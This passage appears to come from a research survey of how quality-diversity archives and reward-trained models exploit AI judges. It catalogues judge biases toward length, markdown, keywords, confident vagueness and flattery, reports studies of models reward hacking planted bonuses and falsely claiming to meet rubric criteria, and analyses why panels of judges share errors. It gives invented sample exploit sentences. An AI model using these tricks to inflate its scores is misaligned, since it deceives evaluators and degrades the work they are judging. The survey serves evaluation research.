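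Hsu and colleagues model this kind of crowding. For scores between 0 and 1, they approximate the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), where a larger κ means that more answers crowd near the top. If κ is 1, only 0.5% of answers score 0.995 or more. If κ is 5, about 35% do, which is about 35 answers in a cell with 100 candidates. Hsu and colleagues found that crowding varied widely between prompts. According to their analysis, it is better to pick the top score when high scores are rare, and to choose more cautiously when they are common. An archive always picks the top score, and readers gave low ratings to texts scoring above 0.995, as we would expect if the order of scores in that range is mostly error.

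### Lucky scores and lasting quirks

The model's error term combines luck with the judge's lasting quirks, and selection favours answers whose scores are raised by either. A poem that deserves an 8 may get a 9 from GPT-4 on one call, and the archive keeps that score. The poem will then beat every later poem that scores 8, including better ones.

Scoring the elite again shows how much of its lead was luck. With 100 candidates, an error deviation of 1, and error variance split evenly between luck and quirks, the elite's expected fitness is 3.55. A fresh score would average 2.66, because the lucky part does not repeat. The elite's expected quality is 1.77, so the fresh score would still overrate it by 0.89 on average. Averaging a thousand fresh scores would not reveal this, because the quirks repeat each time.

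Rescoring the opinions and stories is useful only with a reworded prompt, because the same prompt should give almost the same ratio of probabilities.

### How elites pass a trick on

Best-of-n sampling draws answers independently, so a trick is equally likely in every draw. An archive can make a trick more common once an answer that uses it wins a cell, because later prompts use elites as examples.

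In a full opinion archive, each prompt contains elites from three of the 20 cells. If the elite in one cell uses a trick, the trick appears in 15% of prompts. If the elites in five cells use it, it appears in 60%, and with ten cells, in 89%. Not every new text will use the trick, but those that do have an advantage in whichever cell they land. A new text that uses the trick and has the same sentiment as the original can replace it by using the trick more heavily. One that is a little more favourable or hostile lands in another cell and competes there.

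The trick spreads even if the program does not favour high-scoring examples. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) explains that typical versions of MAP-Elites pick parents uniformly from the archive, and that the pressure towards high fitness acts mainly when a newcomer competes for a cell. That competition is enough to spread the trick, because the program picks parents from the texts that won cells.

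Copying also makes bad candidates more common, so a number of candidates that was safe at first may not stay safe. If the overrated phrase in the invented example spreads from one candidate in 50 to one in five, the chance that at least one of the next eight candidates for a cell contains it rises from 15% to 83%.

QDAIF's published texts show this kind of inheritance. In one chain of poems, GPT-3.5 rewrote each poem into the next, and after a certain sonnet every poem opened with "In fields of emerald, a gentle sway", even as the genre and tone changed. GPT-4's ratings don't show whether the line earned points, so this is evidence of copying, not of an exploit. Faults spread in the same way. One of the simpler methods added every new text to its pool of examples, good or bad, and Bradley and colleagues report that low-scoring examples tended to produce more low-scoring texts.

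Selection can also remove a fault if the judge penalises it. Early texts from zero-shot runs often contained stray web addresses and titles, which the judge's prompt for stories listed as undesirable, and in several runs these became less common later. But nothing in the search selected against a fault that the judge missed or rewarded, such as the copied introductory line in the zero-shot opinions.

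Fine-tuning the writing model on elites would make a trick harder to remove. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen texts, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. If those texts share a trick, the model can produce it even when no example in the prompt contains it. Emptying the archive and starting again would no longer remove the trick, and the model could also use it in searches on other topics.

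During a search for two-trait stories, Bradley and colleagues collected up to ten of the highest-scoring texts from each cell and fine-tuned the writing model on them, either once or at regular intervals. Repeated fine-tuning lowered the QD score from 84.1 out of 100 to 78.7 at best. They suspect that the model had learned its examples too closely to write anything new. They published no reader ratings for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model learned tricks for exploiting the judge.

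### Does variety protect the archive?

Dividing the archive into cells plausibly reduces selection for the judge's errors. A search for the single best text would pick one winner from all 2,000 candidates, where m(n) is about 3.4. With 20 cells, each elite has to beat only about 100 others, which lowers its expected error from 2.4 to 1.8 when the error deviation is 1. Cells also keep a trick that works for only one kind of answer from taking over the whole archive. A varied archive also makes the prompts more varied, so the texts are less likely to converge on a single formula.

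QDAIF's reading study allows a rough test of whether variety helps, because it included a search based only on quality. This search kept the 100 texts with the highest fitness, whatever their kind, and drew its examples from them. Its later texts used increasingly similar phrases and styles. Readers gave its texts an average of 3.53, against 3.90 for QDAIF, which is consistent with variety helping. But the fixed prompt, which reuses none of its output, scored higher than both (4.13).

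The comparison is weak evidence because each average covers only 15 texts, and the result differs by task. Quality-only search did worse than QDAIF on stories sorted by genre (2.9 against 3.7) and by ending (3.9 against 4.8), but better on opinions (3.8 against 3.2). Readers saw texts from across the range of each trait, which favoured QDAIF because quality-only search did not try to find good texts at the extremes.

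Variety can help a search exploit the judge. On opinions and on stories sorted by ending, QDAIF reached a higher top fitness than the quality-only search more often than not. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a varied archive offers more starting points for improvement. If the judge's scores are unreliable near the top of the scale, a search that reaches higher scores will also find more of the judge's mistakes. On stories with two traits, however, the quality-only search more often found the highest-scoring text.

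How far a trick spreads across cells depends mostly on how many kinds of answer can use it. Suppose the judge in the voting archive overrates any mention of civic duty. That would help answers in favour of compulsory voting much more than answers against it, so most of the damage would stay on one side. But answers on the other side can use the sentence "this is a clear and well-argued case for compulsory voting" by changing "for" to "against".

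## The quirks that answers exploit: length, keywords, hedging and flattery

Almost any answer, whatever its position, can be made longer, repeat words from the question, hedge its claims or include a compliment, so each of these tricks could spread through a whole archive. Researchers have measured how each one affects AI judges' verdicts, mostly outside archives.

Many of these studies use matched pairs. The researchers take one answer, rewrite it so that a single feature changes, and ask the judge to compare or score the two versions. Both versions make the same case, so a steady preference for one of them must come from the feature. The examples below are all variants of one invented answer from the voting archive:

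> Voting should be compulsory. Poorer people vote less than richer ones, so parties can afford to ignore them. A small fine would bring them to the polls.

### Length

A padded variant might read:

> On the question of voting, the position to take is that voting should be compulsory. It is the case that people who are poorer vote less often than people who are richer, and the result of this is that parties are in a position where they can afford to ignore poorer people. A fine, and it need only be a small one, would have the effect of bringing those people to the polls.

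It is nearly three times as long and adds no reasons. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs of this kind, in which the longer answer had about 2.8 times the length of the shorter. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

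| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama's score means it chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut one answer off partway, so the longer one was more complete, and all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o and Claude can reward length when it adds content. It shows little about the other three, because a simple bias towards length would produce the same verdicts.

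A larger test on newer judges seems to contradict these results. *Reliability without Validity* covers 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the strongest bias in Soumik's pairs, had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003.

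The larger test used ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, which differ in content as well as length. If longer answers are often better, a fair judge should choose them more often, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge ignores padding. The matched pairs are more informative for an archive, because a search can produce a padded copy of an answer that already scores well, which then competes with the original for the same cell.

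*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias in a way that accounts for the quality of the answers. It uses pairs in which the better answer is known, and defines the bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. For example, a judge that is right 95% of the time when the longer answer is better, and 85% of the time when the shorter one is, has a bias of +0.10 towards length. But this measure requires an agreed verdict on every pair, and people may not agree on which answer about compulsory voting is better.

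Layout had an even larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists, over plain prose with the same content (+0.40 to +0.76). On a sample of 30 such pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time. Judges may have learned such preferences from people and exaggerated them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human comparisons from a collection used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The paper also tested reward models on matched pairs for five features, including length, structure and jargon. On average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

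#### The limerick with five stanzas

In QDAIF's archives, the clearest sign of a length effect is in the poems. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* notes that hymns, limericks, ballads and sonnets with higher ratings from GPT-4 tended to be longer, and also fitted their genres better. The printed examples show both tendencies:

| Genre and tone | Lower-rated poem | Higher-rated poem |
|---|---|---|
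| Limerick, reflective | 7 out of 10, one stanza | 9 out of 10, five stanzas |
| Hymn, mysterious | 8 out of 10, two stanzas | 9 out of 10, five stanzas |
| Ballad, happy | 8 out of 10, three stanzas | 9 out of 10, seven stanzas |
| Sonnet, romantic | 7 out of 10, three lines | 9 out of 10, twelve lines |
| Haiku, dark | 7 out of 10, three lines | 9 out of 10, three lines |

A limerick is normally a single stanza of five lines. The poem that got a 7 has that form and about 30 words. The one that got a 9 has about 155 words, and its five stanzas begin:

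1. "There once were some fields, so astoundingly bright"
2. "Each blade in the verdant sea, a dancing sprite"
3. "As rain-drops told riddles on soft petal suite"
4. "'Neath the twilight's glow, we'd discover and delight"
5. "In the end, isn't it a spectacular feat?"

The first stanza would have made a passable limerick by itself. If both poems came up in one search, the long one would take the cell, and a normal-length limerick rated 7 or 8 could not replace it.

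The other genres are weaker evidence of a bias. A sonnet has 14 lines, so the twelve-line poem deserved a higher rating than the three-line one. The two haikus have 13 words each, so GPT-4 does not rate by length alone and can give a 9 to something very short. Length and the rules of the genre favor different poems only in the limericks, a single pair that Bradley and colleagues picked as an illustration.

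The search could easily produce longer poems. It started from a haiku, and each rewriting prompt asked for a poem of "very high, award winning quality" in a different genre. Turning a haiku into a ballad adds lines regardless of what the judge rewards, and some of them can remain when a later prompt turns the ballad into a limerick. Bradley and colleagues found several poems with many five-line verses that GPT-4 had written as limericks and then classified as hymns. They suspect that the religious imagery and the number of verses led to the label. If so, length helped move those poems to another cell and may also have raised their ratings.

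#### Why a search finds some quirks early

Longer answers are often better, which probably helps a search find the length exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a judge to study how quickly a model discovers them. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters towards high-scoring answers. An archive changes only the examples in the prompt, so the timing of discovery would differ.

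Before any exploitation began, the researchers measured how closely each feature went with success at the task:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. On a test of following instructions, the model began to exploit the features in the order of their odds ratios:

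| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at training step |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. The same could happen in an archive. If a long answer wins its cell because it gives several good reasons, later prompts include it as an example, and longer texts become common before padding itself has raised any scores.

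The experiments did not include length, and six runs with exploitation are a small sample. But the general pattern was similar in a second set of runs, on health questions.

#### Correcting for length

One response is to estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount. Soumik credits the idea to Dubois and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 to correct the rate at which one chatbot beats another. In an archive, a simple version would fit a line to the scores of many candidates:

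ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = a + b × log₂(length) + remainder

The slope b is the average gain from doubling the length. The correction subtracts b for each doubling above a standard length and adds b for each halving below it.

Suppose b is 0.6 and the standard length is 100 words. A 200-word answer with a fitness of 0.90 drops to 0.83 after the correction. It then loses to a 100-word answer with a fitness of 0.85, which would be the right result if the extra 100 words were padding.

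The weakness of this method is that the slope also includes any real advantage of longer answers. In the voting archive, longer answers may score higher partly because more of them reply to an objection. If this accounts for 0.4 of the slope and the judge's bias for only 0.2, the fair correction lowers the 200-word answer from 0.90 to 0.88, and that answer should win. More candidates would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise. Separating the two effects requires human ratings or matched pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

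Correcting too much also creates a new exploit. With b at 0.6, a 25-word answer gains 1.2 on the logarithmic scale, which raises its fitness from 0.65 to 0.86. It would then beat the 100-word answer because it is shorter.

### Keywords and rubrics

A judge may also respond to words that match its own question. In the voting archive, the judge asks for a clear and well-argued reply to the question, so a matching variant might read:

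> The question is whether voting should be compulsory, and the clear reply is that voting should be compulsory. The argument is that poorer people vote less than richer ones, so parties can afford to ignore them. A small fine would bring them to the polls.

Search engines have long faced keyword stuffing, and language models that label documents as relevant or irrelevant are vulnerable to it too. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), by Alaofi and colleagues, reports that many models labelled clearly irrelevant passages as relevant when the passages contained the query's words. Many also followed instructions hidden in a passage. The paper's full title demonstrates both tricks by ending with the search phrase "best café near me" and the statement "this paper is perfectly relevant".

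In QDAIF's opinion runs, the prompt gave the writing model keywords from the judge's question, so the search didn't have to find them by chance. The line before each example contained the phrase "vegetables and plant-based foods", so the model saw it several times before it wrote anything.

#### Answers that match a rubric without meeting it

Many judges now use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. Stray keywords are less likely to satisfy a criterion such as "explains how a fine would raise turnout" than a question about relevance. But the judge still has to decide whether the answer explains this or only mentions fines and turnout.

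Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judge's marks. The researchers counted a mark as wrong only if all three rejected it, and found 53,447 wrong marks across four training runs. The four most common types translate to the voting archive as follows:

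| What the judge accepted | Share of wrong marks | Invented example from the voting archive |
|---|---|---|
| One part of a two-part requirement | 32.9% | The criterion asks for an argument and a reply to an objection, and the answer has only the argument |
| The right topic in place of the required claim | 21.1% | The criterion asks how a fine raises turnout, and the answer mentions fines and turnout |
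| A claim that the answer never states | 17.9% | The criterion asks who benefits, and the judge infers it from a remark about poverty |
| A claim without the required support | 16.6% | The answer dismisses the objection about freedom and gives no reason |

The second row is the closest to keyword matching. The first and last rows may do more damage to an archive of arguments, because an answer can earn those marks by naming an objection without addressing it.

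Training made the weak judge's errors more common. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. For the weak judge, the share that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. For the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions.

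An answer can also claim to meet the rubric without doing so. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which answers increasingly made such claims while leaving out the explanation or derivation that the task required. The researchers flagged these claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers from one stage of the run, then had a judge regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for a claim alone. The average score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Part of the drop may have come from the second grading being stricter in general, since the unflagged answers were not regraded for comparison. Even so, a search that relied on the first score would have kept many answers because they claimed to include work that was missing.

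The original scores had also stopped differing for 41% of the prompts, where all eight of the model's answers got full marks.

#### How a rubric makes answers longer

In a second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. They compared a model before and after it was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

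The weighting of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the first kind, so a rubric can make answers longer even if the judge has no bias towards length. The researchers did not try other weightings, so they treat this explanation as plausible but not proven. They checked the panel's marks on single criteria against experts, but did not have people rate the overall quality of the answers.

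A rubric for answers about compulsory voting might list turnout, freedom, the cost of enforcement and the right to cast a blank ballot. The highest-scoring answer could then give each point a sentence without arguing for any of them.

### Hedging

A hedged variant of the voting answer keeps its reasons but weakens its claims:

> Voting should probably be compulsory. Poorer people seem to vote less than richer ones, so parties may be able to ignore them. A small fine might bring them to the polls.

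Hedging is less clearly a fault than padding. On a contested question, the writer's degree of certainty is part of the answer, so if the evidence on fines is mixed, an honest writer will say "might". A judge errs when it rewards or penalises hedging regardless of whether the evidence justifies it.

#### Judges that penalise doubt

The best-documented bias is against hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test in which judges mark answers to factual questions. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to the answers and left the facts alone. The judges could see the right answer for comparison, yet the phrases still changed their verdicts:

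| Judge | Correct answers accepted, no added phrase | With a phrase of confidence | With a phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The figures are for correct answers written by GPT-4. Across the five judges in the study, which included GPT-4o, the effect was smaller in larger models. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct. In another experiment, adding expressions of doubt to a stronger model's answers made judges switch their preference to a weaker model's answers in more than 30% of cases.

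*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same bias in grading job interview answers, which have no single correct version. Language models gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, and every model tested scored the hedged answers lower. Job interviews may give a judge some reason to value confidence, so the result is weaker evidence about essays on public policy.

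#### Judges that reward vagueness

Evidence for the opposite bias comes from vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many general ones. On the benefits of exercise, for example, a specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation, while a vague one says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the vague versions more often than people did. Of the five features studied, the judges and people disagreed most about length and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models learn to prefer vague statements because they are harder to prove wrong.

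The two findings are compatible, because a vague answer can still sound certain. For example, "Compulsory voting goes to the heart of rights, participation and the health of democracy" expresses no doubt but takes no position. A judge that marks down "probably" might still reward that sentence. The evasive answers that do best in an archive may therefore be confident but empty, rather than ones that express uncertainty.

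None of these experiments used a contested question. The vagueness test mostly used questions about language technology, where a specific answer is clearly better. For compulsory voting, the result may depend on the judge's prompt, as in two invented candidates for the "balanced" cell:

- "There are good arguments on both sides of compulsory voting, and reasonable people disagree about it."
- "Compulsory voting would make parties listen to poorer people, but it would also fine some who abstain on principle. It is worth having only if the ballot includes a blank option."

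A judge prompted to look for fairness could prefer the first answer, which offends nobody, while one prompted to look for a well-argued reply should prefer the second, which gives a reason on each side and then reaches a view. The studies so far don't show how often a judge prompted to look for a well-argued reply would still choose the first answer.

#### How hedges enter an archive

By default, language models seldom hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Hedged candidates may therefore be rare at first, unless the examples in the prompt contain hedges.

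QDAIF's seeded opinion runs began with three hand-written texts, and the neutral one is such an example. It opens "I do not have an opinion on eating vegetables and other plant-based foods", and then says only that some people prefer one diet and some another. This gives the writing model an example that treats declining to answer as an acceptable kind of opinion.

Hedging can also change an answer's cell. Suppose the diversity judge places the original voting answer at 0.96, in the "strongly for" cell, and the hedged variant at 0.90, in the "for" cell. A search could then fill two cells with one argument by adding a few softer words. Readers would disagree about whether this is a real difference in position or the same answer twice.

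### Flattery

Flattery can take three forms, and they work differently in an archive:

| Form | Opening added to the voting answer |
|---|---|
| Praise of the asker | "That is a perceptive question." |
| Agreement with the asker | "You are right about this." |
| Praise of the answer | "The case below is clear and convincing." |

Answers on either side can praise the asker, so praise could spread to every cell. Agreement is possible only if the asker has expressed a view. If the question in the judge's prompt is "Isn't compulsory voting the only fair system?", only answers in favour can add "you are right". That half of the archive may then have higher fitness throughout, and someone comparing the two halves could conclude that the case for compulsory voting is stronger.

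#### Praising the asker and agreeing with the asker

Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to make it more flattering, then rewrote the result to remove the flattery. Because both versions had been rewritten, a judge could not tell them apart by traces of the rewriting. Three people compared each pair and decided by majority vote.

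People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the three AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The paper's sample answer both agrees with the user ("You're absolutely right") and compliments them on an "insightful question", so we can't tell how much each contributed to this large effect. Reward models in the same study chose flattering answers about as often as people did, so the bias may be stronger in general-purpose judges like QDAIF's.

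Flattery was unlikely to appear in QDAIF's runs because the texts were not replies to anyone's question. It would be more likely in an archive built with a chat model, particularly if both the writer and the judge see a user's message that states an opinion.

A search also has to produce a compliment before the judge can reward it. In one set of runs, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for blessing phrases (good wishes to the reader). The model learned to exploit the bonus on health questions but not on the instruction-following test. The researchers suspect the phrases were too rare in the second setting for the model to find in the available training time.

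#### Praising the answer

The evidence on self-praise comes from training runs rather than matched pairs. Of the features that Wang and colleagues' model exploited on the instruction test, self-praise took the longest to discover, though the model produced it easily when asked, in 95% of 300 attempts. The figure for the fixed format was 66%. In almost every run with exploitation, the share of answers using the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after exploitation began, with the fixed format as the exception.

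Rewarding self-praise also made the model worse at its task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training. Training with an ordinary judge raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was artificial, so these results don't measure how often real judges reward self-praise.

*OPD Before RL* is better evidence on that point, because nobody had planted a bias in its judge. The claims in that run were also more specific than compliments. A judge may ignore "this is a brilliant answer" and still accept "this answer derives the result in full", which looks like a fact about the text. In the voting archive, a claim like that would be "the objection about personal freedom is answered above", in a text that mentions freedom nowhere else.

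### Which quirks have appeared in archives

Evidence from archives is uneven, and for some quirks there is none:

| Quirk | Seen in an archive? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, in QDAIF's poems | Whether GPT-4 rewarded length itself or the better fit to genre |
| Keywords | Yes, in near-copies of the reference phrase when closeness to it set the fitness | How much the shared vocabulary raised scores from the AI judge |
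| Matching a rubric | No, only in training by reinforcement learning | Whether selection without training finds the same gaps |
| Hedging and vagueness | No, only in judge studies | Which way judges lean on contested questions |
| Praise of the asker, or agreement | No, only in judge studies | How much each contributes |
| Praise of the answer | Yes, in one zero-shot story run | Whether the praise caused the high fitness |

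Someone with a finished archive could settle several of these questions with little extra work. They could cut the padding, echoed words or praise from each elite, leave the argument unchanged, and have the same judge score both versions. For the five-stanza limerick, this would mean asking GPT-4 to rate the first stanza by itself.

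## Scoring with several judges

A trick that works on one judge may fail on another. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests scoring each text with several different models, in the hope that they have "uncorrelated blind spots", but does not test this. How much using several judges helps depends on how the program combines their scores and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Five ways to combine scores

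Suppose that five judges score answers for the "for" cell of the voting archive. The elite is the plain argument about poorer voters and a small fine. A challenger makes the same argument and adds "The objection about personal freedom is answered above", although it mentions freedom nowhere else. Judges A, B and C accept the claim, while D and E mark the answer down for it (all numbers are invented):

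| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Challenger | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Elite | Challenger | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.74 | Elite |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.91 | Challenger |
| Lowest score | 0.78 | 0.30 | Elite |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.48 | Elite |
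| Majority vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | Challenger |

The median and the majority vote ignore how much lower D and E scored the challenger than the other judges did. The mean takes this into account, but keeps the elite only by a small margin. If E had given the challenger 0.65, the challenger's mean would have been 0.81 and it would have replaced the elite.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that when judges' scores are averaged, one judge's overestimate can be enough for an answer to exploit the mean. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one judge does not overrate the answer, but one judge's mistake can then give a good answer a low score. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Coste and colleagues use the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight that the user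 chooses.

### Why correlation matters

Suppose that each judge's error has variance σ² and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The sum of k errors has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of r × σ² each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean error:

variance of mean error = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, because averaging can't remove an error that the judges share. The panel is as good as this number of independent judges:

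effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.6, five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and ten to about 1.6. Adding more judges can never raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The earlier model of one cell shows what this means for an archive. With 100 candidates, and with quality and a single judge's error both having a standard deviation of 1, the mean score selects these elites:

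| Judges | Elite's quality | Elite's error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, r = 0.6 | 1.93 | 1.32 |
| Any number, r = 0.6 (limit) | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Five, independent | 2.29 | 0.46 |

The correlated panel gains less than a third of the quality that five independent judges would add.

An average correlation can also hide a serious weakness that the judges share. Five judges might disagree about most answers and still all believe an answer that falsely claims to have dealt with an objection. Selecting by their combined score would then favour answers that make this claim, and none of the five rules would prevent it.

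### Ensembles of reward models

The first experiments with several judges used reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used a larger reward model in place of human readers, as Gao and colleagues had in 2022. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between people.

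The researchers then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With the noisy labels, answers chosen by the mean score eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew, but answers chosen by the lowest score or the variance penalty did not. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 75%. Gains mostly levelled off at four or five judges. When the researchers instead trained the writing model on the scores, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules reduced exploitation, but prevented it only when combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

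These results may be too favourable, because the stand-in reader was a model and the five judges were trained on its verdicts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead trained their reward models on human preferences. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training with ensembles whose members also had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language.

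On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the writing model's ordinary output. The rate was 85.3% with one judge, 87.3% with five judges that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. Taking the mean of the judges' scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. One possible reason for the contrast with Coste and colleagues is that Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 summaries. A QDAIF opinion cell has about 100 candidates, which is closer to 64 than to the 12,500 in Coste and colleagues' work.

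Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what happened when they trained writing models on the combined score. Several habits grew because all five judges rewarded them:

- In a chat assistant, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

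Training changes a model more than selection does, so an archive might develop these habits more slowly. But the ensemble did not protect against them, even when its judges were pretrained separately.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a similar failure with language-model judges. When judges share a doubt about some kind of answer, a model trained on their scores learns to refuse, and using a jury doesn't prevent this.

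### Judges from different companies

The reward models in those ensembles had much in common, but models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

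*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. It also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after allowing for accuracy. If one model writes all the answers in an archive, this preference may raise every candidate's score equally and change no winners. It matters more if several models write the answers.

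Two studies measured the effective number directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers where the right choice was known.

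| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The small models' errors were less alike than the frontier models' errors, but far more frequent. On pairs that both panels judged, the small models averaged 63% accuracy and the three frontier models averaged 92%. A panel of weak judges can therefore choose badly even if it scores well on independence.

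Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although finding the best judge requires knowing the right answers. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Using one judge per model family did not help, and more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

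Calling one model several times adds even less, because its errors tend to recur. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes. They also found that panels of different models did worse than they would if their errors were independent.

The effective number can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which, for some pairs of answers, judges sensitive to the order of the answers helped make the majority verdict wrong. As the share of these pairs rose to 20%, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the share of correct verdicts among those with the most support fell to 79%. This kind of failure could easily occur in an archive. Four of the five judges in Soumik's tests strongly favoured markdown, so a majority vote among them would probably favour it too.

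All these panels judged questions with a reference answer. Kim and colleagues collected résumé ratings, which are closer to essay scores. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated some of the résumé-job pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between the model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. But any oddity in the human ratings counts as an error that all the models share, so the true correlation may be lower. Nobody appears to have published a correlation for judges of arguments on contested questions, where people would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

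### When judges disagree about the stance

On a question such as compulsory voting, one judge may give an answer a low score because it penalises an exploit that the other judges reward, or because it marks down the position the answer takes.

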